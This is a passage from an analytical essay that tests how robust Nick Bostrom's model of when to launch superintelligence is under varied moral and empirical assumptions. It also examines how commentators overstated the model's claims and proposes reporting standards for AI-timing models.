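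A fixed end date may not be enough to end a pause on time, because the people in charge can change their minds. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even if nobody changes their mind, the decision may always fall to healthy people with decades left to live, who have good reason to wait a little longer. Bostrom's basic model gives the same launch date when recalculated a year later, but only if the person deciding then has the same death rate and goals. A model of a real pause therefore needs assumptions about who will decide when it ends and what they will want by then.

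## Which conclusions survive when moral and empirical assumptions vary together?

Most of the calculations so far change one assumption and keep the rest fixed. That shows how each assumption affects the result, but people seldom disagree about only one thing. Someone who cares mostly about future generations and someone who cares mostly about people alive today may also disagree about how fast safety research advances and how likely a nuclear war is. To test whether a conclusion holds across such disagreements, a modeller needs to change several assumptions at once, which is called joint variation.

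### Two changes that do not add up

Bostrom finds that discounting can either delay or hasten a launch, depending on how good life after it would be, so varying the discount rate alone can mislead. The table shows the best waiting time under his formula, assuming a starting risk of 50 percent and 10 percent yearly safety progress.

| | No discounting | Discounting of 3 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
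| Life after launch no better than now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |

A modeller who starts in the top left corner and changes one input at a time finds that discounting lengthens the wait by two years and a better life shortens it by less than two months. Adding these effects gives a wait of 11.2 years, but changing both inputs together in the model gives 6.7 years. Statisticians call it an interaction when the combined effect of two changes differs from the sum of their separate effects.

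The formula in Bostrom's appendix shows where the reversal happens. Let $\rho$ be the discount rate and $k$ the quality of life after launch, relative to life now. The risk threshold is then

$$p^*=\frac{m_0+\rho-(m_1+\rho)/k}{m_0+\rho+r}.$$

A higher discount rate raises this threshold, and so brings the launch forward, whenever

$$k>1+\frac{m_0-m_1}{r}.$$

With 10 percent yearly progress, this means life after launch has to be about a quarter better than life now, as mentioned earlier. With 1 percent progress, it has to be 3.4 times as good. Whether discounting delays a launch therefore depends on both a moral assumption about how good the later life is and an empirical one about how productive safety research is.

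How much discounting lengthens the wait also depends on how good life is after launch. With 1 percent progress, a starting risk of 50 percent and no discounting, the best plan is to launch at once. A 3 percent discount rate lengthens the wait to 29 years if life after launch is no better, but leaves it at zero if life is twice as good.

### Searching the whole range of inputs

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, use geometry to argue against changing one input at a time. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, explain the argument with a cube. Each side of the cube is the range of one input, and the modeller's best guess is at the centre. Changing one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never the corners, where several inputs take extreme values together. All the points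 the modeller tries lie within the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills about half of the cube when there are three inputs, but only 0.25 percent when there are ten.

Bostrom's model with discounting, quality of life and curvature has seven inputs, so the share is just under 4 percent. Such a small share would be harmless if the effects of the inputs simply added up, because the results at the faces would then determine those at the corners. The discounting example shows that the effects do not simply add up in a timing model.

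Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once. The modeller gives each input a plausible range, draws values for all of them at random, runs the model and repeats this many times. The results show how uncertain the answer is, and the modeller can then work out how much of that uncertainty comes from each input. A common measure is

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(E[y\mid x_i]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)},$$

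where $y$ is the model's answer and $x_i$ is one input. It is the share of the variance in the answer that would disappear, on average, if the modeller learned the true value of that input. A second measure, the total index, also counts the input's interactions with the others.

If the four waits in the table above are equally likely, the first measure gives 53 percent for quality of life and less than 1 percent for discounting, and the interaction between them accounts for the other 47 percent. Discounting adds about two years to the wait in one row and removes two and a half in the other, so on average it appears not to matter. But its total index is nearly half, so a modeller who looked only at the first measure would wrongly leave it out.

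Few modellers of comparable decisions use such methods. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed 131 papers that use real options, models in which an investor decides whether to invest now or wait. Two-thirds of the papers changed one input at a time, 22 percent changed two, and only four papers used global methods. The review included only papers that mention sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords, so practice in the whole field is probably worse. Bostrom's tables combine seven starting risks with several rates of progress under different moral assumptions, which is more thorough than the analysis in most of those papers.

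Modellers vary one input at a time partly because they then know what caused any change in the answer. Saltelli and colleagues suspect that modellers also avoid an honest analysis because it may produce a range of answers too wide to be useful. A timing model could produce such a range, but readers are better off knowing if it does.

When inputs vary widely, a modeller can still reach a usable conclusion by stating it more loosely. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) varies the size of the risk and how much of it spending can remove, among other things. Jones concludes that for most of the combinations he considers, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations count for nothing. This claim concerns spending rather than timing, but joint variation can support claims of this kind because they set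 a minimum and specify how widely it holds.

### Choices that have no range

Random draws suit numerical inputs better than they suit a choice between two objectives or between curves. Nobody can measure, for example, how often the person-affecting view is true. For such choices, a modeller can list the reasonable options and run every combination, as psychologists do in a multiverse analysis.

Steegen and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalyzed a published study which reported that single women were less religious on fertile days of their cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. To get from the questionnaires to a result, the original researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, which women counted as single and whose answers to leave out. Steegen and colleagues found 120 reasonable combinations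 of these decisions for the first experiment, of which only seven gave a statistically significant result. For the second experiment, 88 of 210 combinations did.

The exercise also showed that the result for the women's social and political attitudes depended largely on one decision, whether to count someone "dating or involved with only one partner" as single. A clearer question would have been an easy way to remove that uncertainty.

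Steegen and colleagues admit that choosing the options takes judgement and that some may be better than others. Counting combinations therefore does not measure probability. If a modeller adds five more curves that all favour waiting, the share of combinations that favour waiting goes up even though nothing in the world has changed. Averaging can be just as misleading, since averaging a wait of a few months with one of 60 years gives a wait that neither planner wants.

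### A small grid

Bostrom planned to analyse the impersonal objective alongside the person-affecting one, but set it aside because his paper was already long. The grid below is a new, unpublished calculation that combines both objectives with three shapes of safety progress and two starting risks.

The person-affecting planner keeps the basic model's death rates and follows the earlier rule for any path of launch risk, waiting as long as $-p'(t)+m_1>m_0(1-p(t))$. For the impersonal planner, $m_1$ drops out and a yearly extinction hazard $h$ replaces the death rate, so this planner waits as long as

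$$-p'(t)>h\bigl(1-p(t)\bigr).$$

The three shapes are the steady curve, the slowing curve and the curve with a floor from the earlier comparison, again with $r = 0.1054$ and a floor of 10 percent.

Take the slowing curve, $p_0/(1+rt)$, with a starting risk of 50 percent. Its rate of fall is $rp^2/p_0$, so the person-affecting planner launches when

$$0.2107\,p^2+0.025\,p=0.0243.$$

The solution is a risk of 28.5 percent, which the curve reaches after 7.1 years. The same method gives the waits in the other cells, also in years.

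| Safety progress | Starting risk | People alive today | Long-term future, 0.1% hazard | Long-term future, 1% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20% | 0.7 | 29 | 7.9 |
| Steady | 50% | 9.4 | 38 | 16.6 |
| Slowing | 20% | 0.4 | 35 | 5.3 |
| Slowing | 50% | 7.1 | 62 | 14.8 |
| Floor at 10% | 20% | 0 | 23 | 2.4 |
| Floor at 10% | 50% | 8.3 | 37 | 15.5 |

When the starting risk is 50 percent, the recommended wait ranges from seven to 62 years across the grid. The conclusion that launch should be delayed therefore survives, but the length of the delay depends on the assumptions. When the starting risk is 20 percent, the planners disagree even on whether to delay. The person-affecting planner would launch within a year on any of the three curves, while the impersonal planner would wait at least 23 years if the hazard is 0.1 percent.

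### Slower progress can shorten or lengthen the wait

With a hazard of 0.1 percent and a starting risk of 50 percent, replacing the steady curve with the slowing one shortens the person-affecting planner's wait from 9.4 years to 7.1 but lengthens the impersonal planner's wait from 38 years to 62.

This happens because risk falls by different amounts each year under the two curves. At first, it falls less under the slowing curve, so a planner who loses a lot by waiting stops sooner. But under the steady curve, there is eventually little risk left to remove. After 24 years, a starting risk of 50 percent has fallen to 4 percent under the steady curve, but only to 14 percent under the slowing one. From then on, risk falls more each year under the slowing curve, which gives a planner who loses little by waiting a reason to wait longer.

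The last column shows that this is not a moral difference, though it looks like one. With a hazard of 1 percent, the slowing curve shortens the impersonal wait too, from 16.6 years to 14.8. The effect depends on whether the best wait on the steady curve is longer than about 21 to 23 years, a threshold that varies with the starting risk. The length of that wait depends as much on the background hazard as on the objective.

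### How a factual disagreement can outweigh a moral one

Raising the extinction hazard from 0.1 to 1 percent a year cuts the impersonal wait on the steady curve from 29 years to about 8, or from 38 to about 17. Either way, the wait falls by 21 years, closing three-quarters of the gap between the two objectives. An impersonal planner who puts the hazard at 1 percent therefore waits only about seven years longer than someone who counts only the living, but 21 years less than an impersonal planner who puts it at 0.1 percent.

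The person-affecting planner can even have reason to wait longer than the impersonal one. If the person-affecting planner expects medicine to cut the death rate to 0.5 percent a year soon, whether or not there is a launch, the best wait on the steady curve is 24 years from a starting risk of 50 percent. For an impersonal planner who puts the extinction hazard at 1 percent, it is 17 years.

The variance in the grid also shows that whether moral or empirical assumptions matter more depends on the hazard. If the hazard is 0.1 percent, the choice of objective alone accounts for 77 percent of the variance in the best wait, and the starting risk for 10 percent. If the hazard is 1 percent, the objective accounts for 29 percent and the starting risk for 65 percent. These shares describe only the cells in the grid.

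A hazard of 1 percent a year is very pessimistic. It implies that humanity has only a 37 percent chance of surviving a century without a launch, compared with 90 percent at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Someone who finds a 1 percent hazard implausible can ignore the last column, and the moral disagreement then matters most.

### The cost of choosing the wrong cell

Picking the wrong date can do little harm even when the two dates are far apart. Suppose the person-affecting planner with a starting risk of 50 percent expects steady progress and waits 9.4 years, but progress turns out to be slowing and the best wait would have been 7.1 years. The mistake shortens a life expectancy of about 840 years by six years, less than 1 percent.

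The impersonal planner makes a much larger timing error, waiting 38 years when 62 would be best. Waiting the extra 24 years would raise the chance of a good future by only about one percentage point, from 86.6 to 87.7 percent.

Using the other planner's date does far more harm. On the steady curve, waiting 38 years cuts the life expectancy of people alive today from about 910 years to 565. Waiting only 9.4 years lowers the chance of a good long-term future from 95 percent to 81. For these curves, agreeing on an objective matters more than agreeing on the exact shape of safety progress, which matters less than the spread of dates suggests.

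### Sorting the claims

The grid and the earlier calculations make it possible to sort the main claims by how much variation they survive.

| Claim | Where it holds | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A higher starting risk never brings the best date forward | Throughout | Faster safety progress when the starting risk is higher |
| A higher background hazard never makes the best date later | Throughout | A hazard that remains after a successful launch |
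| From a starting risk of 50 percent, some waiting is better than none | Throughout the grid | Safety progress below about 3 percent a year, if only people alive today count |
| From a starting risk of 20 percent, launch within a year | People alive today only | An impersonal objective, or a more realistic pattern of deaths |
| The best delay is usually less than ten years | People alive today only | An impersonal objective with a low extinction hazard |
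| The acceptable launch risk does not depend on the starting risk | Steady progress, with or without a floor | Slowing progress |
| Develop the system quickly, then pause | A burst of safety progress once the system exists | Progress that is equally fast beforehand |
| Wait 9.4 years | One curve, one death rate and one objective | Almost any change |

The first two claims hold for many more curves than the three in the grid. An extra point of starting risk does less harm when the launch is late, because research has had time to remove more of it and fewer people are left to be harmed. Raising the starting risk therefore always strengthens the case for a later launch. This holds only if launch risk falls over time, but it doesn't depend on a particular formula. Raising the background hazard increases the harm from any given wait, whatever path launch risk follows.

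Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays tend to be modest depends on the objective. He writes that his robustness checks shift the recommendations "in predictable directions without overturning the basic result". That is a fair description of his checks on discounting, quality of life and curvature, but they all count only people who already exist. In the grid, the result held under a different objective only in some cells with an extinction hazard of 1 percent.

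The claim that discounting delays a launch fits none of these groups. It holds for one objective and one curve, and only if life after launch is not much better than life now.

### What the grid leaves out

The most important assumption left unvaried is the rate of safety progress, which stays at 10 percent a year. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the person-affecting planner would launch at once if progress were below 2.3 percent a year on the steady and slowing curves, or below 2.9 percent on the curve with a floor. The agreement that some waiting is best therefore depends on safety research being reasonably productive.

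The inputs may also be related. Someone who thinks advanced AI is very hard to make safe might expect both a high starting risk and slow progress. That person would find the cells with a 50 percent starting risk and 10 percent progress unlikely. Steegen and colleagues left inconsistent combinations out of their analysis, and a fuller grid would need to leave them out too or give unlikely combinations less weight.

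All the person-affecting cells assume a constant death rate of 2.5 percent, although assuming a fixed age of death moved the date by four to five years in an earlier calculation. No cell includes a burst of progress, safety tests or a planner who gives some weight to both objectives. Varying all of these would require many more cells. Three options for each of six further choices would turn the 18 cells into more than 13,000, and a modeller would have to sample them at random instead of printing them in a table.

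The grid also assumes that the planner can choose any wait, with no rival to interrupt it. In one of Gan's examples, an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of safety research to keep later dangers under the regulator's ceiling, but the leader is only 12 months ahead. The speed of AI development also matters. When Gan lengthens the final stage of development from 18 to 36 months, the risk that remains after a 24-month joint pause rises from 7 to 26 percent. A planner in that position might be unable to keep up any wait in the grid that is long enough to help.

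## How do claims come to exceed what the model supports?

When people shorten a timing model's result for a headline, they usually cut the conditions first. "Launch within a year", for example, holds from a starting risk of 20 percent if only people alive today count, their death rate is constant and safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. Other exaggerations start earlier, when the author chooses which checks to run or makes a mistake in the code.

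### Conditions that drop out

Bostrom opens his abstract by comparing the development of superintelligence, without qualification, to risky surgery rather than Russian roulette. He says in the next sentence that he is taking a person-affecting stance, but he doesn't repeat this qualification when he writes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". The abstract also includes the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" without the disclaimer that precedes it near the end of the paper. There, Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", then offers the slogan as a possible practical upshot for anyone who wants one.

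The wording also differs between two copies of the paper, both labelled version 1.0. In the PDF on his website, Bostrom writes that it becomes "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the copy on the forum LessWrong, he writes that it becomes "plausible". Both copies add that this holds even on very pessimistic assumptions about risk, but in the basic model that is true only if the alternative is never to launch. With a starting risk of 95 percent and 10 percent yearly safety progress, an immediate launch gives people an average of 70 years, compared with 40 if there is never a launch and about 787 if the launch is delayed by 15.5 years.

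The LessWrong copy also begins with a note, missing from the PDF, that other important factors would have to be considered before deciding which timeline is best overall. Where such warnings appear matters because many people read only part of a paper. In four LessWrong comments, the writers say they skimmed the paper, read only parts of it or did not read it at all.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, complained in the comments that a reasonable paper would have had its decisive assumption up front, with an explanation of how strongly the conclusions depend on it. Bostrom replied, "More up front than in the title?", referring to his subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. Habryka answered that existing people care about the future of humanity too, so readers cannot learn from the subtitle that the model ignores this concern. He also objected that Bostrom states conclusions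 such as the surgery comparison without an "if".

Bostrom is right that he didn't hide the assumption that only existing people count. Another commenter, who had not read the paper, asked the AI model Claude to list the paper's assumptions and got an accurate answer within seconds. Habryka's point about the conclusions is stronger, because a reader who learns of the assumption on the first page still has to remember it 20 pages later, when Bostrom no longer mentions it.

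Häggström makes the more serious accusation that Bostrom's statement of the person-affecting stance is a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom put forward a reckless policy and disown it when someone objects. Häggström admits that the exchange he has in mind is hypothetical, but something close to it did happen on LessWrong, where Bostrom answered a critic by quoting his own disclaimer. Bostrom had published the disclaimer before anyone objected, though, so it was not an excuse invented afterwards. Häggström's other complaint is harder to answer. Bostrom chose which analysis to publish first, and he says that the impersonal one "might never get done".

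### How others retold the paper

In February 2026, the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted Bostrom's abstract without comment and without the subtitle he relied on in his reply to Habryka. The abstract still mentioned his "person-affecting stance", but only readers who knew the term would have understood it.

A longer retelling, Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), explains the person-affecting stance in plain words and includes a section on the paper's limits. But it calls the paper a "mathematical case for cautious acceleration" and presents it as a change of mind, although Bostrom says he would not argue that the stance is correct. It also shortens the recommended pause to "perhaps weeks to months" and later rules out years, whereas Bostrom wrote of months or a small number of years, such as the 1.3 years in the earlier example.

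Two commentators on opposite sides treated Bostrom's calculation from one moral premise as a statement of what he believes. Mindplex reports that Beff Jezos, a leading figure in effective accelerationism (a movement for faster technological development), praised Bostrom for endorsing acceleration, and that Émile Torres, a longtime critic, condemned the paper as a summary of what is abhorrent in Bostrom's worldview.

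### When critics overreach

The 97 percent figure from the launch-or-never comparison caused the most heated misreading. When Bostrom denied that it marks an acceptable risk, the reader he was answering explained that they had meant acceptable under the model, not acceptable to Bostrom. But Bostrom had invited the misreading by titling the table of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk".

Häggström writes that in some cases Bostrom's paper recommends launching immediately at a 95 percent risk of disaster. This is literally true of only one of the 28 entries for a 95 percent starting risk in the paper's four main tables, which combine starting risks with rates of safety progress. That entry assumes that safety research achieves nothing and that people do not discount the future. With a discount rate of 3 percent, it becomes "never". Yet Häggström goes on to reject a policy of giving people radical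 life extension at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone, as if Bostrom usually proposed this trade.

Bostrom says in the abstract, and again when he sets out his framework, that he leaves out future generations. Another commenter nonetheless wrote that he had left them out without clearly saying so.

### Checks that the author chooses

Bostrom reports that his robustness checks do not overturn his basic result. How informative such a report is depends on which checks the author chose, and authors usually choose them hoping that the result will survive. No check can show whether the result depends on an assumption that every version of the model shares. The table compares what Bostrom changed with what he kept.

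| Changed in at least one version | The same in every version |
|---|---|
| Starting risk and pace of safety research | Research never makes a launch more dangerous |
| Discounting, quality of life and curvature | Only people alive today count |
| Death rate while waiting | Everyone faces the same death rate |
| Whether tests can reveal the risk | The worst result of a launch is that everyone dies |
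| Whether development can go faster | A successful launch extends every life equally |

Bostrom discusses the fourth assumption in the right-hand column, but only in the direction that favours a launch. He points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one with the wrong goals, might not kill everyone, so people could accept an even higher chance of misalignment. A reader raised the opposite possibility, that a near miss might leave many people in permanent servitude.

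The basic model can include this. Let $B$ be the number of life-years that people lose on average in a failed launch, over and above death. The risk threshold becomes

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}\cdot\frac{1400}{1400+B}.$$

Suppose one failed launch in ten leaves people alive for 1,400 years, in a state as bad as life after a successful launch is good. Then $B$ is 140. With 10 percent yearly safety progress, the threshold falls from 18.6 to 16.9 percent, and the best wait at a starting risk of 50 percent grows from 9.4 to 10.3 years. If every failure ended this way, the threshold would be 9.3 percent and the best wait 16 years.

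Another reader questioned the assumption that everyone would benefit equally, since the rich might keep the treatments for themselves. If only a tenth of people gained the longer life and the rest kept their present 40 years, the threshold would be 14.8 percent and the best wait would be 11.5 years. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching would drop from 97 to 77 percent.

Both changes lengthen the wait, but by much less than switching to the impersonal objective does. Bostrom's result therefore holds up better against these two objections than his critics might expect. He could not have learned this from his own checks, because he didn't vary either assumption.

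### Advice or exercise?

In 2014 the finance economist Paul Pfleiderer gave the name "chameleon" to a model whose assumptions have little connection to the real world but whose conclusions people apply to real policy. When someone questions the assumptions, the model's defenders reply that it is only a theoretical exercise and that all models simplify. One of his examples is a model used to argue that banks should borrow heavily. It leaves out most of the reasons heavy borrowing by banks worries regulators. Pfleiderer also warned that a skilled theorist can find assumptions to support almost any conclusion, so deriving a result from a model is weak evidence that the result is true. He wanted economists to compare a model's assumptions with what they already know about the world before using it to give advice.

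Bostrom's statements show both halves of this pattern. In the paper, he writes that the analysis of AI timelines is relevant to chip export restrictions, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. These measures would probably slow AI, and he thinks policymakers should know whether that is desirable. In the comments, he describes his formal models as mostly illustrations, and even the most elaborate one as very schematic.

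These statements are compatible, since an illustration can draw attention to a cost that policymakers have overlooked. But it can't establish whether slowing AI would be good or bad overall. With a starting risk of 20 percent and an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a five-year delay is too long for the person-affecting planner and much too short for the impersonal one.

The pattern can also involve different people, as when an enthusiast quotes the slogan and a defender points to the disclaimer. Commenting on Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit predicted that people would cite it for a vague sense that acceleration is desirable and, if challenged, fall back on a technically correct calculation with almost no relevance to policy. Jezos's praise bears out the first half of the prediction. Bostrom can't control how others use his work, but a slogan is much easier to use this way than a table.

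### Exact figures built on guesses

The economist Charles Manski calls exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions "incredible certitude." In one of his examples, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated in March 2010 that the proposed health care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave no range, although the figure depended on how millions of patients, employers and insurers would react to a complicated law.

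Bostrom's tables also give figures that follow from the formula but are far more precise than its inputs. With a 3 percent discount rate, a starting risk of 95 percent and safety progress of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 783.8 years. An entry in another table is 3.1 days. Bostrom rounded average remaining life to 40 years. If he had used 42, which is closer to the population figures he cites, the 783.8 years would have become about 812. If safety progress were 0.2 percent a year instead of 0.1, a difference too small for anyone to measure, the wait would be about 400 years.

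Climate economists have argued for years about this problem in integrated assessment models, which combine simple models of the climate and the economy to estimate how much harm each tonne of carbon dioxide does. In 2013 Robert Pindyck argued that these models were close to useless for judging policy, because the modeller chooses the discount rate and the function that turns warming into economic damage has almost no basis in theory or data. He noted that one well-known analysis implied a cost of about $20 a tonne or less and another a cost of more than $200, largely because they used different discount rates. He thought the equations made such numbers look more scientific than they were.

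Other climate economists replied in 2017. John Weyant argued that the models are useful for understanding how the parts of the problem interact, even when their forecasts are poor. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock defended their continued use in US regulation while calling for better research on damages. Officials weighing a rule's costs and benefits must put some value on emissions, and leaving carbon out amounts to valuing it at zero.

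Weyant's defence also applies to timing models, because they show how death rates, launch risk and safety research interact. Their numbers are harder to defend. Climate modellers can draw on well-tested physics for half of the problem, and they have some data on how heat affects harvests and health. The safety progress curve in a timing model has the same role as the damage function in a climate model, but even less evidence supports it.

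### Errors in the code

Even if every assumption is reasonable, the computer may have solved the model incorrectly. In 2024 Houlden, an economic modeller, extended Jones's model by letting a planner pause before running a dangerous AI. Running the AI carries a yearly extinction risk that starts at 1 percent and falls during the pause, for instance by 10 percent a year. In the published table, pausing was worthwhile only if the risk fell fairly fast and the planner either discounted the future very little or valued extra consumption almost as much when rich as when poor.

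In August 2025, Houlden announced that the code behind this table contained an error. It had found local optima instead of global ones. A local optimum is better than any nearby option but may be worse than one further away. With the corrected code, pausing was best in some additional cases, so the error had made pauses look less worthwhile than they were in the model.

This mistake is easy to make with timing models because a short wait can be worse than launching immediately, even when a long wait is better than either. In the earlier example of a late burst of safety progress, a program that starts at zero and tries only nearby dates would select an immediate launch and miss the much better date almost nine years away.

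Houlden left the original table in place, with a notice about the error at the top of the page, so anyone who copies the table without the notice will spread the wrong result. Bostrom cites the work in a footnote without mentioning the correction, but he uses none of its numbers. A reader found the misprint in Bostrom's own table because the model was simple enough to recompute.

### The dispute over AI 2027

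Several of these problems affected *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI overtakes human researchers within about three years. Many readers took the year in the title as the forecasters' central estimate. The forecasters later explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year and that their medians fell after it.

A model published with the scenario estimated when AI would be able to do the work of the best human programmers. In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of its equations and code. One target was a curve on which the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles again and again, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the total time for any number of doublings can never exceed

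$$\frac{5}{1-0.9}=50\ \text{months}.$$

On this curve, AI becomes able to do tasks of unlimited length in just over four years, almost regardless of what it can do today. The critic argued that the forecasters had given little evidence for this shape, and that a graph they had used to publicise their work showed a curve their model did not produce.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied that month. He accepted several criticisms, including the one about the graph, and revised the write-up. But he defended the accelerating curve, arguing that an AI able to complete a one-year project needs few new skills to complete a two-year one. This is a plausible reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't support 10 percent over any other figure. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one.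 Much of the shift came from a different way of modelling how AI speeds up AI research.

Lifland's critic also objected to people basing major life decisions on such a model. Lifland answered that someone who ignores short timelines is also betting on a forecast, namely that advanced AI is a long way off.

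## What should authors of a timing model report?

Many exaggerated claims start with something missing from the paper, such as a condition, an unfavourable check or the code behind a table. Researchers in other fields have had the same problem and drawn up lists of what a modelling paper should contain. Timing modellers could borrow from these lists, although there is little evidence that they improve papers.

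### Standards in other fields

Health economists compare treatments by their costs and benefits, often with models that reach decades into the future. Their main reporting standard is the *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022). It lists 28 items, and authors should mark where in the paper each one appears. They should say which perspective they took and why, because a drug that saves a hospital money may cost the patient's family more. They should also give a reason for their discount rate, describe who gains and who loses, report how uncertainty affects the findings, and say where to find the model if it is public. If they leave an item out, they should write "Not reported".

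Ecologists introduced the ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details) protocol in 2006 for agent-based models, which simulate individual animals or people. The results of such a model can depend on small choices, such as whether foxes hunt before or after rabbits breed. Modellers who follow ODD therefore describe everything in a fixed order: the model's purpose, the things in it, the sequence of events, the ideas behind the design, the starting conditions, the input data and each sub-model. Another researcher should be able to rebuild the model from this description alone. Bostrom's model of safety tests needs a similar description, because its planner does research, runs tests, revises beliefs and makes decisions in turn.

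In a 2020 manifesto on how models can serve society, Saltelli and colleagues ask modellers to test their assumptions, avoid needless complexity and false precision, be open about whose interests and outlook shaped the model, and admit what they do not know. Saltelli also helped develop sensitivity auditing, a set of seven rules published in 2013. Besides checking how the answer changes with the inputs, an auditor asks why the modeller chose those inputs and that question, and whether anyone shrank or inflated the uncertainty to suit a conclusion. For example, an auditor who saw only Bostrom's launch-or-never comparison would ask why it excludes launching later.

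### Do authors follow such standards?

Reports in health economics have become more complete. *Methodological drivers, reporting completeness, and transferability in HPV vaccination economic evaluations*, a 2026 review, checked 33 evaluations of HPV vaccines against CHEERS. Average completeness rose from 72.0 percent for 2004–2010 to 76.8 percent for 2011–2017 and 81.6 percent for 2018–2025. In a 2021 review of genetic tests for breast cancer risk, *Population or family history based BRCA gene tests of breast cancer*, the average was 85 percent for older studies and 95 percent for those published since about 2018.

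These trends do not show that CHEERS caused the improvement. The first version appeared in 2013, yet completeness in the HPV review rose by 4.8 points both from the first period to the second and from the second to the third. Stricter journals or longer online appendices could have produced the same steady rise. Neither review compared authors whose journals required the checklist with similar authors whose journals did not.

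Authors also tend to skip the items that would constrain them most. *Methodological heterogeneity and equity challenges of distributional cost-effectiveness analysis in healthcare*, a 2026 review, examined 28 articles on how health programmes affect different groups. Every article covered 18 of the items, but ten gave incomplete information about discounting, and none mentioned an analysis plan, which states in advance the calculations the authors intend to run. None of the 18 studies in *Economic evaluations of next-generation sequencing for targeted therapy* reported a plan either. An author without a plan could have satisfied this item by saying so in one sentence. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Mobile Health (mHealth) Interventions for Older Adults*, an older review of phone-based health care, found that only seven of 12 studies gave details of their sensitivity and uncertainty analyses.

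Husereau and colleagues cite a sample of 50 articles that mentioned the CHEERS checklist, of which only 42 percent used it appropriately. They strongly discourage adding up the items into a score, but the sequencing review does this, with a maximum of 28 points. Adding up the items lets a clear title make up for a missing discount rate. Even a perfect score would not show that a model is right. *Cost-effectiveness of iStent-based trabecular micro-bypass stenting combined with cataract surgery*, a review of treatments for glaucoma, treats complete reporting as a sign of openness, not validity.

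This experience suggests that a standard for timing models should be short and should not produce a score. Where possible, each item should also call for a result that others can check.

### Eight things to report

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The objective, in the first sentence of the abstract | Changing it can move the date by decades, and many people read no further |
| A table of assumptions, sorted by kind and source | Readers can tell descriptions of the world from mathematical conveniences, and measurements from guesses |
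| The value at which each input reverses the recommendation | Readers who disagree with an input can see whether it matters |
| Results under at least two objectives, with other inputs varied at the same time | Checks under one objective cannot show how far the result depends on it |
| Results that did not survive a check | Without them, a lucky choice of checks looks like a robust result |
| Options and actors left out | A date can be the best only among the options in the model |
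| Public code, with a test for global optima | Other people can find mistakes, including a best date that beats only its neighbours |
| What the model cannot support | Readers can tell an illustration from advice |

Several of these items adapt existing rules. The objective in a timing model has the same role as the perspective in CHEERS. The list of missing options extends the CHEERS rule that authors describe the alternatives they compared. CHEERS also covers public models, but it has no item for reversal values or for conclusions that failed.

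Each entry in the table of assumptions needs two labels, one for its kind and one for its source, because assumptions of the same kind can have different sources. For example, two assumptions may both describe the mechanism, but one comes from death records and the other is a guess. Moral premises need their own group.

An author can test for a global optimum by calculating the result of a launch in every month of the next century. For a simple model, a laptop can do these 1,200 calculations almost instantly. If any of those dates gives a better result than the program's answer, the program has stopped at a local optimum.

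Authors should choose a second objective that differs from the first in whose interests it counts. Comparing discount rates of 1.5 and 3 percent varies an input, but both versions may still leave out future people.

### An example of reversal values

Bostrom's basic formula is simple enough to solve for the points where the model's optimal choice changes from waiting to launching at once. In the table, one input changes at a time.

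| Input | Value used | Launch at once from 20% risk | Launch at once from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly safety progress | 10% | Below about 9.2% | Below about 2.3% |
| Death rate before launch | 2.5% a year | Above about 2.7% | Above about 10.7% |
| Life expectancy after launch | 1,400 years | Never, however long | Never, however long |

If the starting risk is 20 percent, a small error in either of the first two inputs reverses the advice. If it is 50 percent, the death rate would have to be more than four times as high to reverse it. The last row could save readers a long argument about whether 1,400 years is too low.

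Authors should also say how much the planner would lose by doing the opposite of what the model recommends. From 20 percent, this planner would lose almost nothing by launching at once instead of waiting.

Reversal values for single inputs can make a recommendation look safer than it is. From a starting risk of 50 percent, doubling the death rate to 5 percent cuts the best wait from 9.4 years to 4.3, and halving safety progress to 5 percent cuts it to 8.8. Together, the two changes cut the best wait to six months, although neither input is close to its own reversal value. Authors should look for a plausible combination of changes that reverses the advice and report it with the table.

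### How two papers measure up

Bostrom and Gan already do much of what the standard requires.

| Item | Bostrom | Gan |
|---|---|---|
| Objective first | Second sentence, in a technical term | Opens with the regulator's two promises |
| Assumptions sorted | Spread over the text, notes and appendices | Table sorted by source |
| Reversal values | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Lowest productivity of safety research at which the plan works |
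| Two objectives | Only people alive today | Catastrophe risk and lost services, but not whose interests count |
| Failed results | Says that discounting can change direction | Names the one comparison that changed direction |
| Options and actors left out | Says that nobody controls the date | Lists six limits |
| Code and optima | Full formulas, but no link to code | Web page that runs the model, and repeated searches |
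| What the model cannot support | Near the end, next to the slogan | Says that the inputs are judgements, not estimates |

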